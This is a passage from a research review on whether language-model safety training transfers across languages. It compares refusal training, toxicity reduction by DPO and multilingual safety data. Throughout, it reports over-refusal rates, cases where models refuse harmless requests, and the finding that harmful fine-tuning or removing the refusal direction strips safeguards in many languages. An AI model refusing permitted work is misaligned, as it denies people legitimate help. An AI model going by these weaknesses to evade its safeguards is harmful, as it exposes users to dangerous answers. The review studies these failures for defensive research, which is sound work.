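Meta's separate safety filter, Llama Guard 3, also works less well outside English. Its training data was originally in English and later expanded to other languages. The filter caught 93% of the harmful examples in Meta's English test and about 80% in the multilingual one. Applied to both requests and answers, it reduced the largest Llama 3 model's violations by 86% in English, 77% in German, 51% in Thai and 48% in Italian. Italian is not a low-resource language, so scarcity of text alone does not explain the filter's weaker results. The larger reduction in English came with a larger increase in false refusals, which doubled in English but rose by only 29% in Italian.

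When Krasnodębska and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on RefusEU, it gave harmful answers to no more than 2% of requests in any of the twelve languages, and it almost always refused with the same short English sentence. A model that had learned to refuse mainly from English examples might well behave like this, but the test can't establish how OpenAI trained it. Its low rate of harmful answers may also be partly due to over-refusal, which Neuwinger and colleagues found to be frequent in this model.

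## Why training against toxic text spreads better than training to refuse

Training models in English to be less abusive has spread to other languages more easily than training them in English to refuse harmful requests. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li and colleagues used English examples to train models to avoid insults, threats and obscenity, and the models then wrote far less toxic text across 17 languages. They contrast this with the weak spread of refusals in *The Language Barrier*.

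In the toxicity test, a model is given the beginning of a text, often an abusive one, and writes the next few words. It passes if those words aren't abusive, whether or not it has detected that the beginning was. But a dangerous request may contain no offensive words, and the most harmful answer may be polite and fluent. To refuse, the model has to detect the danger and then write something very different from the answer it would otherwise give. It can fail at the second step even after detecting the danger. When Zhao and colleagues removed the formatting markers that follow the user's request, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

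### English training, tested in 17 languages

Li and colleagues used DPO to train six models, most of them base models, on 24,576 English preference pairs. Each pair had a prompt, a toxic continuation and a preferred, non-toxic one. They tested the models on about 1,000 prompts from RTP-LX, a multilingual set designed to draw out toxic text. Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt, and an automatic scorer, Perspective API, rated their toxicity from 0 to 1.

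The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the 17 languages. It also gives perplexity, which measures how badly another language model predicts the text (lower means more fluent), and the share of distinct words, a measure of diversity.

| Model | Toxic at least once, before | After | Relative fall | Perplexity | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
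| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% | 18.7 to 23.7 | 0.52 to 0.49 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% | 18.6 to 25.4 | 0.52 to 0.52 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% | 19.1 to 21.6 | 0.51 to 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% | 14.3 to 17.0 | 0.57 to 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% | 16.3 to 19.9 | 0.53 to 0.48 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% | 15.8 to 18.3 | 0.51 to 0.43 |

English appears to be one of the 17 languages, but it can't explain these averages. Even if mGPT's English rate had fallen to zero, the other 16 languages would have averaged only 4.1%.

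The training also raised perplexity by 13% to 37%, and diversity fell in four of the six models. Some of the rise in perplexity may not reflect a loss of fluency, because abuse is the most predictable way to continue an abusive text, so a polite continuation scores worse. Li and colleagues also gave BLOOM 7.1B three tests of general ability in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, and its scores hardly changed. However, its score on one of them, MMLU, was only 27% to 29% before the training, barely better than guessing, so it could not have fallen much.

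Toxicity fell less in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues think this is because they trained these models with low-rank adapters, which adjust less than 2% of the trainable weights, but trained all the weights of the two small models. When they trained BLOOM 1.7B both ways, the version with adapters remained more toxic. This supports their explanation, but size could also matter, since they didn't train all the weights of any large model.

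### Neurons that work in many languages

To explain the spread, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT at its multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of artificial neurons found in every layer. Each neuron has a *key vector*, which acts as a detector, and a *value vector*, which is its output. If *x* is the model's internal representation of the current token, a neuron with key vector *k* and value vector *v* has the activation

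*a* = σ(*k* · *x*)

and adds *a* × *v* to the representation. The function σ keeps large positive inputs and shrinks negative ones towards zero. When *x* matches the key, the activation is large and the neuron adds a lot of its value vector, which makes certain words more probable. A neuron that detects abusive text and makes swear words more probable will tend to prolong the abuse.

The researchers searched for such neurons using only English text. They trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, on mGPT's activations to separate toxic from harmless English comments. This gave them a direction for toxicity. They then picked the 100 value vectors closest to that direction and kept those whose neurons were active, on average, while the model continued English prompts from RTP-LX. This left 36 of the model's 196,608 MLP neurons.

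Although the search used only English, these neurons work in many languages. One value vector promotes words for sex in English, Russian, Arabic and other languages, and another promotes words for insults, corruption and fraud in several languages. The key vectors also respond to toxic prompts in many languages. After DPO on English pairs, the average activation of the 36 neurons fell in every language tested.

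The selection was rough. Several of the 36 neurons have no recognisable toxic theme and promote exclamations or word fragments. The probe's 94% accuracy is also only slightly better than that of a classifier that labels every comment harmless, which would have been right about 90% of the time.

Changing the neurons' activations gives stronger evidence. When the researchers lowered all 36 activations, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. When they raised the activations of four neurons with sexual themes, mGPT continued "I want to" with obscene text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Changing the activations of a few neurons can therefore increase or reduce toxic output in several languages.

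This doesn't establish that DPO reduces toxicity mainly through these neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that idea on four other models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In each pre-DPO model, they set only the 256 most toxicity-related neurons to their average post-DPO activations. If DPO worked mainly by quieting such neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced 24% of the effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

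DPO instead made small changes to the activations of neurons throughout the MLPs. Slightly more than half of the neurons contributed less to toxicity afterward and the rest contributed more, but the net effect was to reduce toxicity. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the changes that reduced toxicity, they nearly matched or exceeded DPO's full effect.

The two sets of results are compatible because Li and colleagues chose how much to change their 36 neurons, and DPO may change the same neurons much less. Their intervention shows what effect the neurons can have, while the copying experiment measures how much of DPO's effect passes through such neurons. Yang and colleagues used only English prompts and didn't test mGPT, so we don't yet know whether the many small changes also explain the spread to other languages.

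### Which languages gain most

Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues proposed that training in English helps another language more the more similarly the model represents the two, and they measured this similarity with *bilingual sentence retrieval*. They took 200 toxic prompts available in every test language. For a Hindi prompt, for example, they found the English prompt with the most similar internal representation and counted a success if that prompt was its translation. They did this at every layer and averaged the results.

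In mGPT, toxicity fell by a larger percentage in languages with higher retrieval accuracy, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.59 in BLOOM 1.7B, 0.66 in BLOOM 7.1B and 0.78 in Llama 2. These figures are imprecise because they are based on so few languages. For mGPT, a 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

The correlation also has several possible causes. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest improvements, and they share an alphabet and many related words with English. The four languages that improved least had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Similar representations could be why English training helps, or plentiful text and closeness to English could produce both the similar representations and the improvements.

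Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, used the same English pairs on newer models and mostly did not find the same relationship. They measured the similarity of translated sentences directly instead of counting successful retrievals. In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, toxicity fell more where similarity was greater, but in Aya Expanse it fell less. A language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text, was a more consistent predictor. Toxicity fell more in languages with more text in the Gemma and Llama models, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.60, but not in the two Aya models.

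### How much of the contrast is due to the task?

Both lines of research tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, so their results can be roughly compared. English toxicity training made the model 61% less likely, on average, to produce a toxic continuation. In *The Language Barrier*, English safety training halved the model's rate of harmful responses in English, but the average rate across Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French fell only from 75% to 71%. The toxicity test also covers these four languages. The contrast therefore can't be due only to the choice of model, or to the Hausa and Kamba tests that made refusal look especially hard to spread.

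The training method could still explain much of the difference. *The Language Barrier* used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, not DPO. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO on four chat models. Both methods used the same English prompts and non-toxic continuations, but DPO also used toxic continuations. The table shows the average toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations, across 16 languages other than English.

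| Model | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

DPO made every model less toxic, though Gemma only slightly, while supervised fine-tuning made them all more toxic. This is probably because supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of good text, and DPO also lowers the probability of bad text. Whether toxicity reduction spreads well therefore depends on the training method.

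Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, also got mixed results from supervised fine-tuning, using 300 neutral sentences per language. In Aya Expanse, English training raised average toxicity by 2 points from a baseline of 23. Toxicity rose in English too, so the training failed even in the language it used. German training worked better, lowering toxicity by 12.8 points in German, 17.2 in Spanish and 8.4 in English, but by only 2.7 in Arabic.

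DPO can also spread refusals well across languages. In the English-only experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues, harmful answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fell by at least 88% in each of the eight languages shown earlier, a larger relative fall than for any model of similar size in the toxicity test. Neuwinger and colleagues, who trained in many languages at once, found that adding DPO after supervised fine-tuning lowered the average violation rate outside English in four model families, in one case from 2.6% to 0.5%.

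However, that Llama model had once been trained to refuse, whereas Li and colleagues started mainly from base models, which had no such training to recover. A fair comparison would need to use DPO to train a base model to refuse, and none of the experiments described here did that.

### Suppressing a response and building one

The difference in starting models may explain the contrast. A base model already writes toxic text in many languages, so English training only has to weaken an existing behavior. But a base model does not refuse consistently, so training has to create that behavior, and the model then has to apply it to requests in languages for which it has seen no examples. If this is right, toxicity training spreads for the same reason as harmful fine-tuning, which also only has to weaken an existing response.

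*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) suggests that the difficulty in spreading refusal training across languages might lie in a model's last layers. The study examined refusal in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. At a middle layer, the model's internal direction for harmful requests was almost the same in English as in five Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The change that produces a refusal came mostly in the last layers, where the languages had much less in common.

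Sarvam-30B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks called experts. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to harm. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at the middle layer, but at most two at the last layer.

If other models work this way, English refusal training might strengthen late components that Bengali hardly uses, while English toxicity training weakens neurons that serve both languages. This is speculative, because Kompella and Mahajan studied only one model in depth and the evidence on toxic neurons comes from a much smaller, older one. The separation between languages also can't be complete, since Miao and colleagues found that languages share a small set of pathways that affect refusals.

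A third kind of training, *knowledge editing*, makes targeted changes to a model's weights to alter particular behaviour. It doesn't always transfer well across languages, even when it is called "detoxification". *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) reports that English edits mostly failed to protect models in other languages, except when a method called DINM was used on Qwen2-7B. However, the test measured how often a model withstood attack prompts, so despite the name, this kind of detoxification may be closer to refusal than to continuing a text politely.

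### Easier tests and missing languages

The measures also make toxicity training look better. A meaningless continuation usually counts as non-toxic, so a model can improve its score by getting worse at a language, but nonsense does not improve the harmful rate used in *The Language Barrier*. A model could also seem less toxic in Hindi by switching to English. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 continued in the wrong language more often after DPO. However, they scored only continuations in the language of the prompt, and including the others made little difference to the results. The two Aya models became less toxic without switching languages more often.

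The choice of scorer also limited Li and colleagues to languages that Perspective API supports, all of them high- or medium-resource. Refusal fails most clearly in languages outside that group. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and Qwen2.5-7B with 74.9%. The 17-language results don't show whether English toxicity training would do any better in those languages. The weaker results in Hindi and Korean suggest that it would help less in Yoruba than in Spanish.

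A direct test would train two copies of one base model with English DPO on the same number of pairs, one copy against toxic text and the other to refuse. Researchers would then test both copies in the same languages, including some like Yoruba and Hausa, and have native speakers check the responses for nonsense. Repeating the experiment on a model that already refuses would show how much of the contrast comes from the starting model. Until then, the Llama 2 results are the best evidence that the task matters, but they can't separate its effect from that of the training method.

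## How much safety data, in how many languages, and at what cost

Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had lost its refusals, and fewer than 3,000 English examples restored them in eleven other European languages. No other study in the table below achieved as much with as little data. The conditions were favourable, though, since the model had once been good at refusing and the languages were all European.

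The other rows come from three studies. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models in 44 languages at once. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained in four languages and tested in ten. Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, trained a model in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore.

| Study and model | Safety examples | Training languages | Untrained test languages | Violation rate in untrained languages | Over-refusal |
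|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnodębska and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,889 | English | 11 European | 58.0% to 2.7% | not in main results |
| Same study, Llama 3.1 70B | 2,889 | English | 11 European | 66.7% to 5.6% | not in main results |
| Same study, Llama 3.1 70B | 17,334 | 6 European | 6 European | 68.7% to 5.2% | not in main results |
| Neuwinger and colleagues, Apertus 8B | about 409,000, half of them harmless | 44 | 16 | 11.0% to 2.3% | 10.3% to 6.3% |
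| Same study, Llama 3.1 8B | the same | 44 | 16 | 16.0% to 2.1% | 4.5% to 5.3% |
| Same study, Olmo 3 7B | the same | 44 | 16 | 15.1% to 3.3% | 2.7% to 19.8% |
| Qin and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, supervised | up to 2,800 per language | English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali | 6 | 27.0% to 25.2% | not in main results |
| Same study, Qwen3 8B, self-distillation | up to 2,800 per language | the same 4 | 6 | 27.0% to 15.1% | not in main results |
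| Lim and colleagues, SEA-Lion 8B | 25,000, half of them harmless | Singlish | English (toxicity test) | 19.5% to 5.9% | 0.2% to 1.0% |

The rates can be compared within a study but not between studies. For example, Qin and colleagues count invalid answers as violations, and Neuwinger and colleagues combine trained and untrained languages in their over-refusal figures.

### Twelve European languages against one

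Krasnodębska and colleagues used 2,889 examples per language and varied the languages in the training set. The table shows average violation rates for the six higher-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and the six lower-resource ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

| Training set | Examples | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
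|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on more languages clearly helped the 70B model. Adding five higher-resource languages to English lowered its average rate in the six lower-resource languages to 5.2%, although the training set included none of those six. In Slovenian, the hardest case, the rate was 11.1% with that training set and 1.5% with all twelve languages.

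For the 8B model, English alone did about as well as any other training set. The paper's table shows the full twelve-language set giving the lowest rates only for the 70B model, although the text claims this for both models. The full set gave the 8B model its highest overall average of the four sets, at 3.5%. The researchers also observe that making a small model answer in the user's language can reduce its safety, which fits the suggestion that the 8B model refused partly by switching to English. The differences between training sets are small compared with the fall from 59%, and each set had only one run per model.

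Every added language also brought another 2,889 examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data. A run with 17,334 English examples would have helped distinguish the two.

In the single-language runs, each copy of the 8B model was trained on the same number of examples. The copy trained on English had an average violation rate of 2.7% across the eleven languages absent from its training. The average was 3.7% for the copy trained on French, 6.2% for German, about 9% for Polish, Spanish and Czech, 11% to 12% for Italian, Slovenian, Slovak and Portuguese, 16% for Lithuanian and 22% for Latvian. The rate after Latvian training was about eight times the rate after English training, but Latvian training still removed nearly two-thirds of the harmful answers in the other languages.

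The order only loosely follows the amount of text available in each language, since Polish did better than Italian and Portuguese. The researchers generated the requests separately in each language, so data quality may explain some of the differences between languages.

### Training in 44 languages at once

Multilingual safety data is hard to produce, partly because a safety-trained model may refuse even to translate a harmful request. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the harmful terms in English requests with blanks, translating the resulting templates, and then filling the blanks with harmful terms in the new language. They also filled the blanks with innocent terms to produce harmless requests with nearly the same wording.

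The researchers turned 2,000 English requests into about 208,000 training examples that call for a refusal and 201,000 that call for an answer. They mixed these with 1.85 million general instruction examples for supervised fine-tuning, then applied DPO using pairs of the model's own answers. For Apertus, a Swiss open model, 91% of the 58,272 DPO pairs rewarded answering a harmless request, because the fine-tuned model rarely complied with a harmful one.

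The test used 200 other harmful requests in up to 60 languages, including 16 that were absent from the training data. On Apertus, the violation rate fell from 10.2% to 1.1% in the trained languages other than English and from 11.0% to 2.3% in the untrained ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it started at 16.0% in both groups and fell to 2.0% in the trained languages and 2.1% in the untrained ones. On Olmo 3 7B, it fell from 24.3% to 2.8% in the trained languages and from 15.1% to 3.3% in the untrained ones.

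When the training set is this broad, an untrained language doesn't need a close relative in it for its rate to fall. Some untrained languages do have one, such as Bosnian, which is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. Basque and Georgian don't, but on Llama, Basque's rate still fell from 29.2% to 1.5% and Georgian's from 21.3% to 2.2%.

Hausa, another untrained language, improved less. Its rate fell from 11.1% to 6.9% on Apertus and from 8.7% to 3.6% on Llama. That is still a bigger improvement than might be expected from *The Language Barrier*, in which English safety training hardly changed Llama 2's answers in Hausa.

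Including a language in the training data doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Olmo's violation rate in Amharic, one of the 44 training languages, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Before the training, Olmo may have written Amharic too poorly to give harmful answers. Something similar seems to have happened when earlier researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and its Swahili became more coherent. The training examples were probably not the problem, since Apertus's violation rate in Amharic fell from 31.8% to 1.3%.

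The measured size of these improvements depends on the judge. On a sample of Apertus's answers to the same test, violations fell under all three judges, by 8.4 points under the main judge and by 6.5 and 13.1 points under the other two.

### The cost in harmless requests refused

The harmless twins are worded very much like the harmful requests, so they can be used to measure over-refusal. The table shows results for three models across the two stages of training.

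| Model | Measure | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Violations outside English | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Apertus 8B | Over-refusal outside English | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus 8B | Over-refusal in English | 20.8% | 10.2% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Violations outside English | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal outside English | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
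| Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal in English | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Violations outside English | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Over-refusal outside English | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Over-refusal in English | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised Olmo's rate of refusing harmless requests tenfold outside English but did not change it in English, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the increase. DPO reversed about a third of the increase in Olmo and nearly all of it in Llama, while Apertus ended up refusing fewer harmless requests than it had at the start.

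Olmo's low starting figure may not have reflected good judgement, because outside English the model answered most requests, harmful or harmless. The training may have taught it to refuse certain wording without teaching it to distinguish harmful requests from their harmless twins. This is a guess, but it would explain why the same safety data raises the figure more in a model with weaker languages. Mislabelled test requests can't explain Olmo's rise, because the requests were the same before and after training.

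The good results for Llama are also less certain than they look. Its refusal rate barely changed on the test's harmless twins, but the training data included twins made in the same way. On OR-Bench, a separate English test of over-refusal, Llama's rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, while Apertus's fell from 82.6% to 34.6%. The researchers judged about a fifth of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless prompts to be harmful, so the ideal refusal rate is above zero, but the two tests still give very different results for Llama.

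The training also reduced the models' general ability somewhat, most visibly on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Llama's score fell from 84.0 to 68.5, Apertus's from 63.3 to 51.4 and Olmo's from 83.0 to 76.2. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data they added caused the drop. The evidence is mixed, because supervised training on the safety data alone barely changed the Llama base model's score (56.0 to 56.3) but lowered the Apertus base model's from 49.9 to 44.7.

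### Harmless examples are part of the safety data

Lim and colleagues ran a cleaner test of what harmless examples contribute. They started with SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted for Southeast Asian languages, and applied KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) after supervised fine-tuning. KTO resembles DPO but learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it can use a harmless request that has only a good answer.

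Including harmless prompts in the KTO data prevented nearly all the over-refusal with no loss of safety. When half the data was harmless, the model refused 99.6% of unsafe Singlish prompts and 1.0% of harmless ones. When the researchers left the harmless prompts out of this stage, it refused 99.3% of unsafe prompts and 30.6% of harmless ones. A model trained using DPO without prior supervised fine-tuning, also on only unsafe prompts, refused 69.4% of harmless ones.

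The paper's abstract claims a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the measured toxicity rate fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, an 83% reduction. The higher figure seems to come from the refusal rate. It is also hard to judge how well the reduction spreads to other languages, because the study's only test outside Singlish was in English, its closest relative.

These results are a reason for caution about RefusEU, the refusals-only dataset of Krasnodębska and colleagues. Neuwinger and colleagues used harmful requests in ten languages to test a released Llama model trained on RefusEU. Its average violation rate outside English was 0.0%, compared with 3.3% for Meta's original. The rate was also 0.0% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which are not in RefusEU. Either refusals spread almost perfectly from twelve European languages, or the model had learned to refuse nearly everything. The test can't show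 which, because it contained no harmless requests.

More selective training might avoid making models overly cautious. Miao and colleagues report that updating only the parameters linked to refusal did not have this effect on their model, but their method still needs text in the weaker languages.

Developers of leading open models have made very different trade-offs between harm and over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues compared eight models on two sets of translated requests. One set was derived from the HarmBench test, and the other contained 500 requests from WildGuardMix, the source of their training data, that they had kept out of training.

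| Model | HarmBench violations | HarmBench over-refusal | WildGuard violations | WildGuard over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 31.8% | 0.5% | 45.1% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.9% | 25.1% | 2.8% | 29.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3% | 7.7% | 5.6% | 12.8% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.1% | 10.2% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
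| Apertus-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 14.2% | 7.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 4.6% | 10.7% | 6.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B looks nearly ideal on the first test but refuses 17% of harmless requests on the second. Gemma-4-31B is the most consistent of the eight models, with both kinds of error below 8% on both tests. Size alone doesn't help much, since the 70B Apertus complied with more harmful requests than the 8B version.

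### When a model can barely write the language

Qin and colleagues include results for an evaluation language in which the model has little ability. They took their training requests only from the English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali versions of XSafety, a professionally translated set of 2,800 requests per language. For the supervised baseline, GPT-4o wrote a safe answer to each request in the same language.

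The table gives violation rates on the MultiJail requests for four of the ten test languages. Of these, only Bengali was in the training data.

| Tested in | Qwen3 8B before | Supervised | Self-distillation | Llama 3 8B before | Supervised | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 22.2% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Italian | 14.0% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 22.5% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
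| Javanese | 19.7% | 35.9% | 17.5% | 39.4% | 6.4% | 11.1% |
| Swahili | 94.9% | 96.2% | 63.8% | 69.5% | 50.8% | 6.0% |

Supervised training more than halved Qwen's violation rate in Italian without any Italian examples. It had no effect in Swahili and nearly doubled the rate in Javanese. The Javanese increase is too large to be due to chance on 315 requests, but it doesn't seem to hold generally. On a second test, PKU-SafeRLHF, the same model's Javanese rate fell slightly, from 18.0% to 16.6%, and the same kind of training made Llama much safer in Javanese.

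Qwen's failures in Swahili come mostly from poor command of the language. After self-distillation, 57.1% of its Swahili answers were invalid and only 6.7% were unsafe, which together make up the 63.8% in the table. The researchers found that the model reasoned safely in English and then failed to write a valid answer in Swahili, which more safety examples are unlikely to fix.

The supervised training that produced Llama's results also lowered its average on a multilingual version of the MMLU exam from 48.2 to 17.7. Guessing would give 25, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many of the questions. With self-distillation, the score was 46.6.

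*Self-distillation* trains a model on its own behaviour instead of on answers from another source. Qin and colleagues used two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example. The teacher receives the same request with its English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training moves the student's predictions for each token towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed. Either the teacher, as in the results above, or the student can generate the text on which their predictions are compared.

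Some tokens in a refusal matter more than others, so the method gives each one a weight,

*w* = (1 − *H* / log *K*) × (1 − *p*),

where *H* is the entropy (uncertainty) of the teacher's predictions over its *K* most likely tokens, and *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's first choice. The weight is large where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. On Llama, the weighting lowered the average violation rate across all ten languages from 4.6% to 2.9%.

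The English version of the request contributed more. In the variant that uses the student's text, Llama's average violation rate was 2.0% when the teacher saw the English request and 8.0% when it did not. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal led to a higher rate, 11.6%, and severely lowered the model's exam score. The method therefore seems to work by applying safety behaviour that the model already has in English, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a model with strong English safeguards.

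The reported cost of generating answers was $650 for the supervised baseline, $1,200 for preference training and nothing for self-distillation. Self-distillation still needs good translations of the requests, which XSafety already supplied.

### The missing curve and the missing repair

A limited literature search found no experiment that increases the number of safety examples in one language step by step and measures refusals in others. All the studies above used one amount of data per language. The smallest amount was 2,889 examples, while Yang and colleagues and Poppi and colleagues removed refusals in several languages with only 100 harmful examples. None of these studies tried to restore refusals with 100 examples, so the results don't yet show that refusals are much harder to restore than to remove.

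A curve would also need to control for data quality. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, though it measured general alignment rather than the spread of refusals. They also describe an experiment in which copying another model's refusals increased successful attacks by up to 16.6 points, because some of those refusals were ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous refusals made the increase smaller.

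None of the studies above repairs a model after harmful fine-tuning. The RefusEU experiment comes closest, but its models had stopped refusing because their refusal direction was removed, which is a narrower change. Harmful fine-tuning can change many more of the weights, so English safety examples might restore fewer refusals. But Zhao and colleagues found that a harmfully fine-tuned model could still recognise harmful requests in English, and safety examples may be able to build on that ability. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a method by Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) that repairs fine-tuned models by adding a "safety vector" to their weights, but that isn't a test of safety examples in one language.

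The nine-language grid of Poppi and colleagues would be a good starting point for such a test. Researchers could take the copies fine-tuned on harmful English, Italian or Bengali examples, give each the same English safety training, and test them again in all nine languages with harmful and harmless requests. They could then repeat the experiment with Bengali safety training to find out whether a model recovers best when its safety training is in the same language as the harmful examples.

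## Where the sharing lies: weights, directions and pathways

Harmful fine-tuning in one language weakens refusals in many others, so those refusals must depend on something the languages share. Researchers have looked for it in a model's weights, in the activations it computes while processing a request, and in groups of neurons that pass signals from layer to layer. They found overlap between languages in all three. It is harder to show that the overlap is related to safety, and harder still to show that it causes training in one language to affect another.

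### The weights that harmful training changes

Poppi and colleagues explain the spread with a measurement they call *Safety Information Localization*. It needs a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, and a few harmful requests with harmful answers. Each weight gets the score

score = |Δ × *g*|,

where Δ is how far the weight moved during fine-tuning and *g* is the gradient of the loss on the harmful examples. (The loss is low when the model finds the harmful answers probable, and the gradient is the change in loss per unit change in the weight.) The product estimates how much moving that one weight changed the loss. A weight that moved by 0.002 where the gradient is 3 scores 0.006. A weight that moved five times as far, by 0.01, scores only 0.001 if its gradient is 0.1. The researchers averaged the scores over the examples and kept the top 20% of the weights.

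The fine-tuning data and the scoring examples can be in different languages. For a model fine-tuned in English, the researchers could therefore find one set of weights with harmful English examples and another with harmful Italian examples, then compare the sets. They define the *shared information ratio* as the number of weights in both sets divided by the size of one set. In a toy model with 100 weights, if each set holds 20 and 14 weights appear in both, the ratio is 70%. Two random sets of that size would share 4 weights on average, a ratio of 20%.

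The table gives the results for Qwen-2. Each row compares the set for the training language with the sets for the other languages and with a set found using harmless instructions in the training language. The last column gives the share of a set that is common to all five languages.

| Training language | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic | Harmless data | All five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
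| English | | 90.5% | 71.4% | 67.7% | 61.5% | 36.2% | 45.8% |
| Italian | 83.4% | | 83.3% | 58.0% | 54.3% | 36.1% | 44.2% |
| Chinese | 69.7% | 84.6% | | 50.4% | 50.4% | 36.9% | 40.7% |

In Llama-3.1, English training gave an overlap of 98.9% with each of French, Hindi, Russian and Tagalog. The overlap across all five languages was 97.9%, compared with 49.2% for harmless data. French and Hindi training gave much lower overlaps across all five languages, 59.5% and 57.0%, compared with 52.7% and 50.8% for harmless data.

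Poppi and colleagues conclude that both models contain safety weights that don't depend on language. For Chinese-trained Qwen-2, the sharing across languages is stronger than the small margin (40.7% against 36.9%) suggests, because the first figure is an overlap between five sets and the second is an overlap between only two. Two random sets would overlap by 20%, while five would have only 0.16% in common (0.2 to the fourth power).

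It is less clear that the shared weights are specific to safety. The harmful examples in the different languages were translations of the same collection, whereas the harmless examples had different content. A fairer baseline would compare harmless English examples with their own Italian translations. If the weights identified from those two sets also overlapped by 90%, the shared weights would be ones that process the same meaning in both languages, whether or not it is harmful. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

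The five sets for a given model also share the same Δ, because it comes from a single fine-tuning run. Only the gradient changes with the language. If a few weights moved much further than the rest, they would appear in every set. This may be why English-trained Llama-3.1 has the same 98.9% overlap with French as with Tagalog, even though the two languages are very different.

The overlap also does not predict well how much a language's violation rate rises. In English-trained Qwen-2, Bengali had a larger overlap than Arabic but a smaller rise, and Chinese had a smaller overlap than Italian but a larger rise.

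### Freezing the shared weights

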